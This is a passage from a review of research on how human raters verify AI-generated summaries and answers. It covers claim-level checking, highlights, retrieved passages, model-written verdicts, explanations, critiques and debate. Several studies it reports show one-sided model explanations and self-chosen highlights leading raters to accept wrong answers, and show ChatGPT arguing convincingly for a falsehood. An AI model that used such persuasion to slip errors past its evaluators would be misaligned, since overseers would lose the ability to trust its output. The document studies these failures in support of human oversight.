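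Of the errors the researchers analyzed, 39% were about the state of a character or relationship, such as whether a man was under pressure from his father, and 32% were about events. Errors about causes and errors about the book as a whole, such as its style or structure, each made up 11%, and 7.5% were about characters' inner thoughts. Fewer than one in 20 summaries had only faithful claims, so nearly all would have failed under the strict rule.

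For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second reader. The two readers of each book agreed on 91.3% of 115 shared claims, but kappa was only 0.62. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.62 with 91.3% agreement implies that chance alone would give about 77%, because most claims were faithful. Individual readers were consistent over time: when the same claim appeared in the first and last summaries they judged, they gave it the same label in all 46 cases checked. But for the other 24 books, the labels came from one reader, and nobody planted errors to measure how many the readers missed.

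Readers can also misremember. When new readers checked Karpinska and colleagues' claims about novels, they agreed with the original labels in 148 of 152 cases. One of the four disagreements arose because a reader confused the book of *The Great Gatsby* with the film. Another was over whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the book mentions only once.

In *PRELUDE* (2025), four raters judged whether prequels about characters from 13 books contradicted the originals. Raters counted as familiar with a book only if they had read it several times and remembered the plot in reasonable detail. They still had to consult the text, and after training they reached a kappa of 0.78. Raters who are familiar with a book know where to look and what seems wrong, but they still need the source for details.

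### Errors that one procedure finds and another misses

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) had the same 96 summaries rated in several ways to see how many errors a good procedure misses. The summaries covered amateur stories averaging 767 words, about three minutes of reading, so every rater could read the whole story.

In the main procedure, three freelancers marked each sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. The freelancers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85. In a second procedure, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a label. In a third, new freelancers judged the summaries after reading a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4. The researchers merged the results and removed false alarms from the third procedure, which left 60 unfaithful summaries.

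| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries found | False acceptance rate | Found by no other procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 42% | 2 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 28% | 4 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 17% | 6 |

The procedure with the highest agreement found the fewest errors. The researchers had agreed on only 46% of their labels before discussion, yet they found 19 unfaithful summaries that the sentence-level raters had accepted. They also missed 11 that the sentence-level raters had caught. The rates of false acceptance may be higher than measured, since all three procedures could have missed the same error. The third procedure found the most errors but also rejected 15 of the 36 faithful summaries.

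A sentence in a summary can match one passage and still misrepresent the story. One summary described a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. The story's early lines support this, but by the end he has lured a woman to dinner to kill her and eat her heart. The raters who judged individual sentences missed the error, although it is obvious once someone points it out.

It isn't clear that dividing the summaries into sentences helped raters find errors. In an earlier test, four freelancers from the same site judged whole summaries and, when their labels were combined, accepted 64%, the same share as the sentence-level raters. The rules for combining votes differed, so this is only a rough comparison. The choice of raters made a much larger difference, as Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97% of the summaries. They rejected at most three of the 60 unfaithful summaries, so their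 false acceptance rate was at least 95%.

Subbiah and colleagues recommend using several procedures and groups of raters. That makes sense for a test set of 96 summaries, but it would be expensive for the tens of thousands of labels that developers use in training.

### Omissions and emphasis

Claim-level rating can't detect omissions, so answer A would score 100% despite leaving out the main cause of the missed target. Kim and colleagues also asked readers to comment on each summary as a whole, and the readers described problems that didn't show up in the claim scores.

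| Model | Faithful claims | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% | 62% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the same share of faithful claims, but readers criticized GPT-4 Turbo's summaries for omissions more often. Claude 3 Opus had the highest share of faithful claims, but readers noticed that at least 20% of its summaries focused too much on endings. Each figure is based on about 25 summaries, and readers chose what to mention, so small differences mean little.

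Asking raters directly about omissions helps, but they often disagree. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed eight crowd workers news articles with questions and answers. Five workers judged whether each answer was complete or lacked minor, major or all relevant information. They also listed the missing sentences and explained their choices. Agreement on whether an answer was complete or not was low, with a kappa of 0.33.

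Some of this disagreement was about importance. For one answer, workers split between "minor" and "major" even though several had noticed the same missing sentences, about Sherpas who might not return. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the labels and explanations into scores from 0 to 100. The scores captured finer differences, but the correlation between workers hardly changed (0.33 before, 0.32 after). The researchers see the disagreement as largely a matter of judgment. Some workers may also have overlooked a sentence, which a more precise scale can't fix.

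Another option is to divide the source instead of the answer. Someone who has read the housing report could list the facts a good answer needs, and raters could check each answer for those facts, as Liu and colleagues' workers did with facts from reference summaries. One careful reading would be enough to rate many answers to the same question. However, each new question needs a new list, and raters won't check for any fact that the list's writer overlooked.

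### True statements that mislead together

Splitting an answer can also remove the connections between its statements. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a machine-written biography that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was known for American football. A rater who checks each date separately would give the biography 100%.

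Chiang and Lee had people group the facts that seemed to describe one person and check each group against a single person's page. For two of the models they tested, this lowered scores by 8 to 16%. One biography of John Hemming combined facts about three men, and its score fell from 100% to 71%. Raters who check isolated claims against many web pages could easily miss this kind of mix-up, because they can't tell from a single claim which John Hemming it describes.

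Changing the order of events can mislead in a similar way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe a story in which Mike is violent toward Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event did happen. They produced 1,303 sets of such summaries from sources that averaged 4,200 words, and tested whether automatic checkers could tell them from accurate ones.

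GPT-4o mini scored the accurate summary higher in only 50.5% of comparisons when it checked one fact at a time, about the same as guessing, and in 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the whole source. Zheng and colleagues didn't test human raters, who might notice a reversed sequence if they saw the full summary. But raters who see only separate claims can't notice it unless the claims include the order of events. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep the time, place and cause with each claim where possible. This let a reader reject the claim that a character became a murder suspect because the killings were meticulous, when the real reason was that he had abused the woman at the center of the case.

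## Do highlights and retrieved passages help raters?

Dividing an answer into statements shows a rater what to check but not where to look. Many tools therefore show the source passages for each statement, either highlighted in the full text or as short excerpts. If the tool picks the right passage, a rater can confirm answer A's $4 million figure in seconds, but the document has no passage that supports answer B's invented warning.

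### How a tool links a statement to the source

A linking tool splits the source into sentences or paragraphs, scores how well each one matches the statement, and shows the top few. The simplest tools count shared words. BM25, a formula long used in search engines, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for passage length. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a working tool that helps scientists check data that a model has extracted from papers. SCILIRE shows the three paragraphs with the highest BM25 scores and puts matching words in bold. Other tools compare passages with the statement by meaning or ask a language model to choose a passage.

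Krishna and colleagues tested eight methods for finding the sentences in a story that support a statement in its summary. They used 125 statements from human-written summaries of science fiction stories, and first marked the best supporting sentences by hand. The best method, a trained model called SuperPAL, ranked the right sentence in its top three 61% of the time and in its top ten 77% of the time. For BM25, the figures were 38% and 56%. The summaries mostly paraphrased the stories, which makes them hard to match by shared words.

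These figures are only for statements that have a supporting sentence. A tool that always shows its best matches will return sentences even for an invented statement, which has no support. For the director's warning, it would probably return sentences about the director or the shortfall, and a hurried rater might mistake one of them for support.

A careful rater would notice that none of these sentences mentions a warning, but that is weak evidence that the warning is invented. Suppose 80 of 100 statements are true, and the tool shows the right sentence for 61% of the true ones. A rater who rejected every statement without visible support would reject the 20 false statements, which have no support to find, and about 31 true ones, so most of the rejected statements would be true.

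Tools do better when the source contradicts a statement, because the contradicting passage usually concerns the same subject. If an answer falsely claims that the director warned of a shortfall, the source sentence "The director did not warn of a shortfall" shares nearly all its words with that claim and would rank near the top.

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarize medical notes and link phrases in the summaries to passages in the notes. Doctors checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct. Another 18 linked phrases with slightly different meanings, and 12 were wrong, mostly because the summary contained a false statement.

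### Highlights in a story

To test whether highlights help raters catch errors, Krishna and colleagues changed 50 statements in summaries of stories, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation. They also adjusted the surrounding text so that the summary didn't contradict itself. Raters judged these statements and 50 unaltered ones, either with no highlights, with SuperPAL's highlights, or with highlights the researchers picked by hand.

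| Highlights | Accuracy | Kappa | Median time per statement | Median time, first five statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Hand-picked | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Even hand-picked highlights didn't improve accuracy, and they saved almost no time overall. Highlights did save time on the first five statements of a summary, where automatic ones cut the time by 27% and hand-picked ones by 48%. Krishna and colleagues suggest that raters later knew the story well enough to find passages themselves. A rater who compares one pair of answers and then moves on to a new source doesn't get to know the source that well, so highlights might save more time in preference labeling than they did here.

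Highlights could not have improved accuracy much in this test, since the raters scored 93% without help. A single sentence in the source can also expose a swapped name or a negation, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether highlights help with invented statements.

Five raters who had used automatic highlights while judging real model-written summaries answered a questionnaire. Four found the highlights useful only sometimes. They complained most about how the highlights handled unsupported statements, loose paraphrases, pronouns and numbers. All five used keyword search, which one considered safer than the highlights, though another used it only for the biomedical papers. Three said that highlights alone were not enough to judge a statement, and the other two said they were enough only for some of the stories. One had tried skimming and concluded that it was easier to read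 the whole document first. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling raters to do this, which improves the check but doesn't reduce how much they have to read.

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight participants rated one tool's source passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in judging answers, though some passages lacked context. One participant liked how highlights within long passages showed which part of the answer each sentence supported. The ratings don't measure whether participants judged the answers correctly.

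### Three paragraphs instead of the article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, measured what happens when retrieved passages replace the source. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person checked 15 AI-written answers about details in three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A language model had written these to be plausible. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

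Participants were split at random into three groups of 54. One group had the full article as a searchable PDF, another had the three paragraphs with the highest BM25 scores, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer. Only the PDF group could open the article.

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
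| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Acceptance rates differed sharply, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Together, the two measures show how many wrong answers raters accepted. A developer who looked only at accuracy and speed would miss this and might choose the explanations, which cut the time by 45%.

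Let *r* be the share of right answers that a group accepted and *f* its false acceptance rate. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the group's acceptance rate *A* and accuracy *C* are

$$A = 0.7r + 0.3f, \qquad C = 0.7r + 0.3(1 - f).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - C}{0.6}.$$

| Calculated from the published averages | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
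|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

These rates are approximate because the 30% was an average. Irons and colleagues also analyzed the wrong answers directly and found that participants with explanations caught significantly fewer of them than either other group.

With explanations instead of the article, people accepted more than twice as many wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was only five percentage points lower because they also accepted nearly every right answer. Out of 100 answers, someone with the article would make about 14 mistakes, and 8 of these would be wrong answers accepted. Someone with explanations would make about 19 mistakes, and 18 of these would be wrong answers accepted.

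People given three paragraphs accepted fewer wrong answers than people given the article, but they also accepted fewer right ones. They were apparently more reluctant to accept any answer, not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to judge it. A developer might welcome this reluctance if false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

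The explanations were also an unusually hard test. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The 60% therefore shows how persuasive a one-sided explanation can be, and a model asked whether the answer was correct might mislead people less.

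The software built each search from the question and the answer, so a wrong answer also affected which paragraphs people saw. This may do little harm when the answer is a location. If "Alberta" appears nowhere in the article, the search depends on the remaining words and could still find the paragraph about Scotland. An answer that lists several threats to an animal is harder to check, because the threats may be spread over more than three paragraphs.

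In an exploratory analysis, the three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as the location or the technology used. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They also did better than people with three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The articles were short and written for the public, so even people with the full text needed less than a minute per answer. With a longer source, BM25 would have to select from many more paragraphs. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the supporting material. The results therefore come from people who looked at the evidence, which many participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never did.

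### Highlights that make a wrong answer look right

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights made by the same model that writes the answer. In their method, highlighted chain of thought, the model repeats the question with tags around key facts, then writes a step-by-step answer with matching tags. Software turns the tags into colors, so a reader can see which fact each part of the answer uses.

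The researchers asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic problems and questions about short passages. Each student judged 10 answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | Average time | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47.26 seconds | 84.48% ± 20.28 | 54.83% ± 30.13 |
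| Without highlights | 62.38 seconds | 78.82% ± 28.26 | 72.21% ± 21.99 |

Highlights made checking about a quarter faster, but students accepted 45% of wrong answers with them, compared with 28% without. If the ± figures are standard deviations between students and the two groups were about the same size, this increase is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gain in accuracy on right answers could easily be.

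In one example, a football kicker made three field goals in the fourth quarter, but the model highlighted only two of them and answered "two". A student who checked only the highlights would have found both kicks in the passage and seen nothing wrong. When the same model writes the answer and chooses the highlights, a fact it overlooks can be missing from both.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the harm from highlights. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a verdict of "incorrect" when a student ran out of time. Students without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones. The paper doesn't separate timeouts from real verdicts.

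Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. They estimate a user's overall accuracy as

$$P = M H_c + (1 - M) H_i,$$

where *M* is the share of answers that are right, and $H_c$ and $H_i$ are the user's accuracy on right and wrong answers. With the figures in the table, highlights come out ahead when *M* is above about 75%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, users would be 81.5% accurate with highlights and 78.2% without. But they would also accept 45 wrong answers in every 1,000 instead of 28.

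### Good and bad highlights

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, varied the quality of highlights. Crowd workers decided whether an abstract described a study of older adults, whether it concerned technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Some groups saw useful highlights on all, two-thirds, one-third or none of the texts, and unhelpful highlights on the rest. Other groups saw several people's highlights combined, or no highlights at all.

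Across 1,337 workers, good highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text on any of three tasks, but bad ones could reduce it. In the task that used Amazon reviews, workers whose highlights were useful only a third of the time were less accurate than every other group.

The harm from misleading highlights was clearest on the abstracts about social technology. Ramírez and colleagues scored the combined judgments with F1, which averages precision and recall, penalizing a low value of either. Without highlights, F1 was 0.72. In the group where one-third of the highlights were useful, F1 was 0.73 on abstracts with good highlights and 0.18 on those whose highlights pointed toward the wrong decision. These two sets contained different abstracts, so the highlights may not explain the whole gap.

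Good highlights saved time on two of the three tasks. On the Amazon reviews, they cut the median time from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. In a more demanding version of the social technology task, where 83% of the highlights were useful, they cut the median time by 34 to 44% and left median accuracy unchanged. Workers whose highlights were all unhelpful were also fairly fast, perhaps because they soon learned to ignore them. A mixture of good and bad highlights may be harder to deal with, since workers can't tell which ones to trust without reading the text.

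Machine-made highlights fell well short of the quality workers needed. Depending on the method and task, 18 to 62% of them were useful, while workers benefited when roughly two-thirds or more were useful. These methods are from 2019, and current models would probably do better. But any tool that must always return something can mislead when the text contains nothing relevant. A question-answering model searched for evidence of social technology even in abstracts about other subjects, and sometimes highlighted misleading text. In such cases, Ramírez and colleagues suggest highlighting what the abstract is about, or nothing.

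### When a link exposes the error

Kambhamettu and colleagues found a much larger benefit. They showed 20 people, mostly from a patient and family advisory council, short medical notes beside AI summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors. Some summaries were linked to the notes, so that moving the mouse over a phrase highlighted the matching passage. People answered 12.5% of the questions correctly without links and 70% with them, and their average time fell from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. Their confidence was about the same either way, so people without links apparently didn't realize how badly they were doing.

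With summaries that doctors had verified, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that was not significant. With faulty summaries, accuracy rose from 12.5% without links to 70% with them. That rise is too large to dismiss, although it comes from only four summaries and the researchers wrote the questions so that people had to notice the error.

Much of the contrast with Krishna and colleagues' experiment probably comes from differences between the readers. Patients may not know where a note discusses their blood pressure, or recognize the abbreviation for it. A link solves both problems. In one case, a summary said that the doctor had ordered tests to monitor blood pressure, and the link led to a line that described the condition as stable. Krishna and colleagues' raters could already find and understand the relevant sentences, so highlights helped them less.

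Highlights and retrieved passages saved time in most of the experiments, at least when the source was new to the reader. Their effect on errors may depend on what the displayed passage contains. A passage that conflicts with the answer gives the reader a reason to reject it, as the line about blood pressure did. A passage that only resembles the answer, or supports only part of it, can make the answer seem verified, as the two highlighted field goals did. This explanation is untested, because none of the experiments used the same highlights to compare answers that contradict the source with answers that invent details.

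### Longer sources

Doctors needed 10 to 25 minutes to check each summary and its links, even though the medical notes were only about 300 words long and the summaries about 150. Verifying the links for a long source would require much of the reading that the links are meant to save.

In *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents*, Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2023) extracted facts from longer texts, judges' sentencing remarks in murder cases, which ran from 500 to 14,000 words. Several automatic methods suggested answers to questions such as whether a killing was premeditated, each with a snippet of text, and a person confirmed or rejected each suggestion.

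Checking a document took 102 seconds on average when each method could offer one snippet and 227 seconds when it could offer three, regardless of the document's length. For documents of 4,000 words or more, the one-snippet version was about ten times as fast as reading. The person made five mistakes in 260 judgments, but recall was 56% with one snippet and 78% with three, because the person couldn't confirm a fact if its passage wasn't shown. Excerpts in legal review also save reading at the risk of missing what the software doesn't select.

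One of the mistakes came from a snippet that left out half of a sentence. The judge had found neither enough premeditation to make the crime more serious nor a lack of premeditation that would make it less serious. The person reading the snippet saw only the part about a lack of premeditation and recorded the killing as not premeditated. This person was one of the researchers and had helped extract facts by hand, so an ordinary rater might make more mistakes.

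*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that links in commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM let users open the source but don't show which statements are most likely to be wrong. A rater with dozens of links and a few minutes has to guess which to check first.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tried to solve this problem with a tool that marks unsupported claims. It also lists source claims that the answer left out, which ordinary links can't show. They tested it with 26 NASA researchers, who edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words based on four papers of 11 to 16 pages each. For comparison, the researchers also used an interface that showed the source text behind a sentence when they clicked that sentence.

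PaperTrail lowered average trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants didn't edit the drafts significantly more. The edited drafts scored 0.75 for similarity to the originals with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, where 1 means no changes. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since they had about 20 minutes per draft and the system was slow. One wrote that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more and check less.

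Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much text people changed, which, as with doctors' edits to AI-drafted messages, doesn't show how many errors they fixed.

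## Does help from another model improve raters' judgments?

Highlights and excerpts leave the verdict to the rater, but a second model can also do some of the judging. Suppose a rater has to check answer B's claim that the director warned of the shortfall. The model could offer a draft verdict ("not supported") for the rater to keep or change, or explain why the claim is or isn't supported. It could write a critique, which lists flaws such as "the report never mentions a warning". Or two models could debate, one defending answer A and the other answer B. Any of these could save the rater a lot of reading, but models make mistakes, and a rater who hasn't read the report may not notice them.

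### Draft verdicts

TREC, the conference behind the Enron experiments, ran a 2024 competition for systems that write answers from retrieved web pages and cite them. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgments of those citations with GPT-4o's. A judge read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and rated the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none. People judged 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's label and another 14 with the label shown, which they could change.

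| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Person and GPT-4o chose the same label | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o chose "partial", person chose "none" | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o chose "full", person chose "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

Kappa, calculated from the published shares, rises from 0.33 to 0.57. The label may have made people notice a detail they would have missed, or it may have anchored them, keeping their judgments close to the first opinion they saw. The topics also differed, so some of the rise may be unrelated to the labels. People didn't approve everything, since the most extreme disagreement in the table was as common as before. Agreement rose mainly where GPT-4o had chosen "partial", a vague category in which someone else's label is easy to accept.

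To find out who was right, an independent judge relabeled 537 of the disagreements without help. On the from-scratch topics, this judge matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original person 31% of the time. If the independent judge was always right, and seeing the label simply made people adopt it in a random selection of these disputes, the gain in accuracy would be

$$16 \times (0.51 - 0.31) \approx 3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

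Of the 16 points of extra agreement, about 8 would be corrections and 5 would be new errors. In the other 3, one wrong label would replace another. So even on assumptions that favor GPT-4o, agreement would rise about five times as much as accuracy.

The re-check can't show how much anchoring there was, because it covered only disagreements and so left out every case where a person accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o. When people did disagree with GPT-4o, the independent judge sided with them just 37% of the time and with GPT-4o 52% of the time. If people had overridden labels only for good reasons, the judge should usually have sided with them. One person's opinion is a shaky standard, though, especially for partial support.

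Thakur and colleagues also looked at why people and GPT-4o made mistakes. People overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of passages, even though most passages were under 200 words. They also sometimes seemed to rely on their own knowledge of the topic when marking a sentence as supported. GPT-4o treated police and security specialists as the same, and it sometimes ignored the end of a sentence.

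GPT-4o was a good substitute for people in ranking the 45 competing systems, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.79 to 0.89. The correlations were only 0.47 to 0.67 for one system's answer on one topic, and these lower figures matter more for training.

### Letting people choose what matters

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Dietz argues that people who review a model's verdict under time pressure tend to rubber-stamp it. In Dietz's prototype, the person works before the model does. The person looks through several systems' answers, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights or writes down the facts that matter, marking each as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model then turns these notes into clear questions and checks every answer against them. The person can preview which answers match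 a question and reword it if it is too broad or too narrow.

This removes the draft verdict that might anchor people, and it leaves the repetitive matching to the model. Dietz describes the tool but does not test it on users, so there is no evidence yet that it improves judgments.

People using Dietz's tool pick the required facts while reading the answers, which can be a problem when the source is long. Someone who hasn't read the housing report might highlight the director's warning in answer B as a fact every answer must have, and the model would then mark answer A down for leaving it out. The approach therefore still needs at least one person who knows the source.

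### Explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people in five groups of 16 judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements about Wikipedia articles. Half were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote explanations from ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

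| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

People judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, 73% with paragraphs and 59% with neither. They took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people followed its explanation 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. Across all claims, people with explanations would have been more accurate if they had copied ChatGPT's verdict every time.

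By the same weighted average that Nguyen and colleagues used for highlights, people are more accurate with explanations than with paragraphs whenever the helper is right more than about 70% of the time. With a helper that is right 95% of the time, they would be 84% accurate with explanations and 78% accurate with paragraphs. But they would also miss more of the helper's errors with explanations (65%) than with paragraphs (46%).

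Adding the paragraphs to the explanation didn't significantly reduce the harm, although people spent 2.7 minutes per claim and evidently read some of them. Showing an explanation for each side did reduce the harm, but it also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. People often chose the side with the better argument, and ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated this and attributed it to Wikipedia, while its opposing explanation correctly gave his rank as fifth.

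In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found less reliance on wrong advice. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, with a model's verdict on each claim and how certain the model was. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

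| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Across the three groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more checking than Kim, Vaughan and colleagues saw. Putting the evidence one click away in the same window probably helped, though the task also differed. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, but Warren and colleagues found no significant effect on reliance. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts each, the results are also consistent with explanations increasing reliance by ten points.

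Every participant saw the model's verdict, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The response options may also explain much of the contrast with Si and colleagues, whose participants had to call each claim true or false. Participants in this experiment could choose "do more research", which made it easy to reject a verdict without finding anything wrong with it, and they also rejected about a quarter of the correct verdicts. Raters who must choose between two answers usually don't have that option.

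### Evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of a model's work help raters. They built a fact-checking model that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checking model's confidence.

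Against labels from high-quality raters, the model was 87.7% accurate, while ordinary raters recruited on Prolific were 75.1% accurate individually and 80.6% by majority vote. People did better on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. There, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's labels for those sentences and the model's for the rest gives

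$$87.7\% + \frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3\% - 60.5\%) \approx 89.3\%.$$

The researchers then took sentences where the model had low confidence and showed different groups of raters different parts of its work on them. Only search results with selected quotations significantly raised accuracy. They helped when the model's verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

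When more raters worked with the quotations, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was 84.5% accurate, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters had done the task before. In a later round, unaided raters had improved to 82.7% on the whole set, and the quotations no longer helped. The full output, with verdict and confidence, now made the more experienced raters significantly less accurate.

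Sending only uncertain cases to people also means that no one reviews the model's confident errors, a problem Dietz warns about too. Based on the published figures, the model made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the cutoff. Jain and colleagues also chose the cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

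### Critiques

A critique is useful if it points out something the rater can check, even if it isn't right about the whole answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write short criticisms of summaries, such as "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." Raters then looked for flaws in summaries of passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,200 to 3,100 words. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Half of the time they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

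People wrote some of the summaries to contain a flaw that was hard to notice. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers also judged whether each criticism was valid.

| Flawed summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
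| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so raters weren't accepting whatever the model wrote. But they submitted more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, by about 70%. In preference labeling, an invalid criticism could lead a rater to choose the worse answer. All of these summaries had a planted flaw, so we can't tell from the table how often critiques lead raters to reject a summary without flaws. Subbiah and colleagues' raters rejected many faithful summaries after reading GPT-4's list of possible errors.

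Critiques can also draw attention to omissions. Most of the model's critiques were about these, though many were minor. On ordinary summaries by the model, raters with critiques found a flaw in 78% of cases, up from 54% without them. Their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and they took only slightly longer.

Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. The help may have been limited by the model's ability to explain flaws. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without producing a critique that showed why. They had first tried using critiques to help people compare two answers, but found that task harder to work with, so their results cover only finding flaws and don't show whether critiques help raters choose between answers, which is the choice a preference label records.

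### Debate

A helper that argues for only one answer can leave out whatever counts against it. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to bring that up. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and it works if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have tested it on the long stories in QuALITY, giving judges two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

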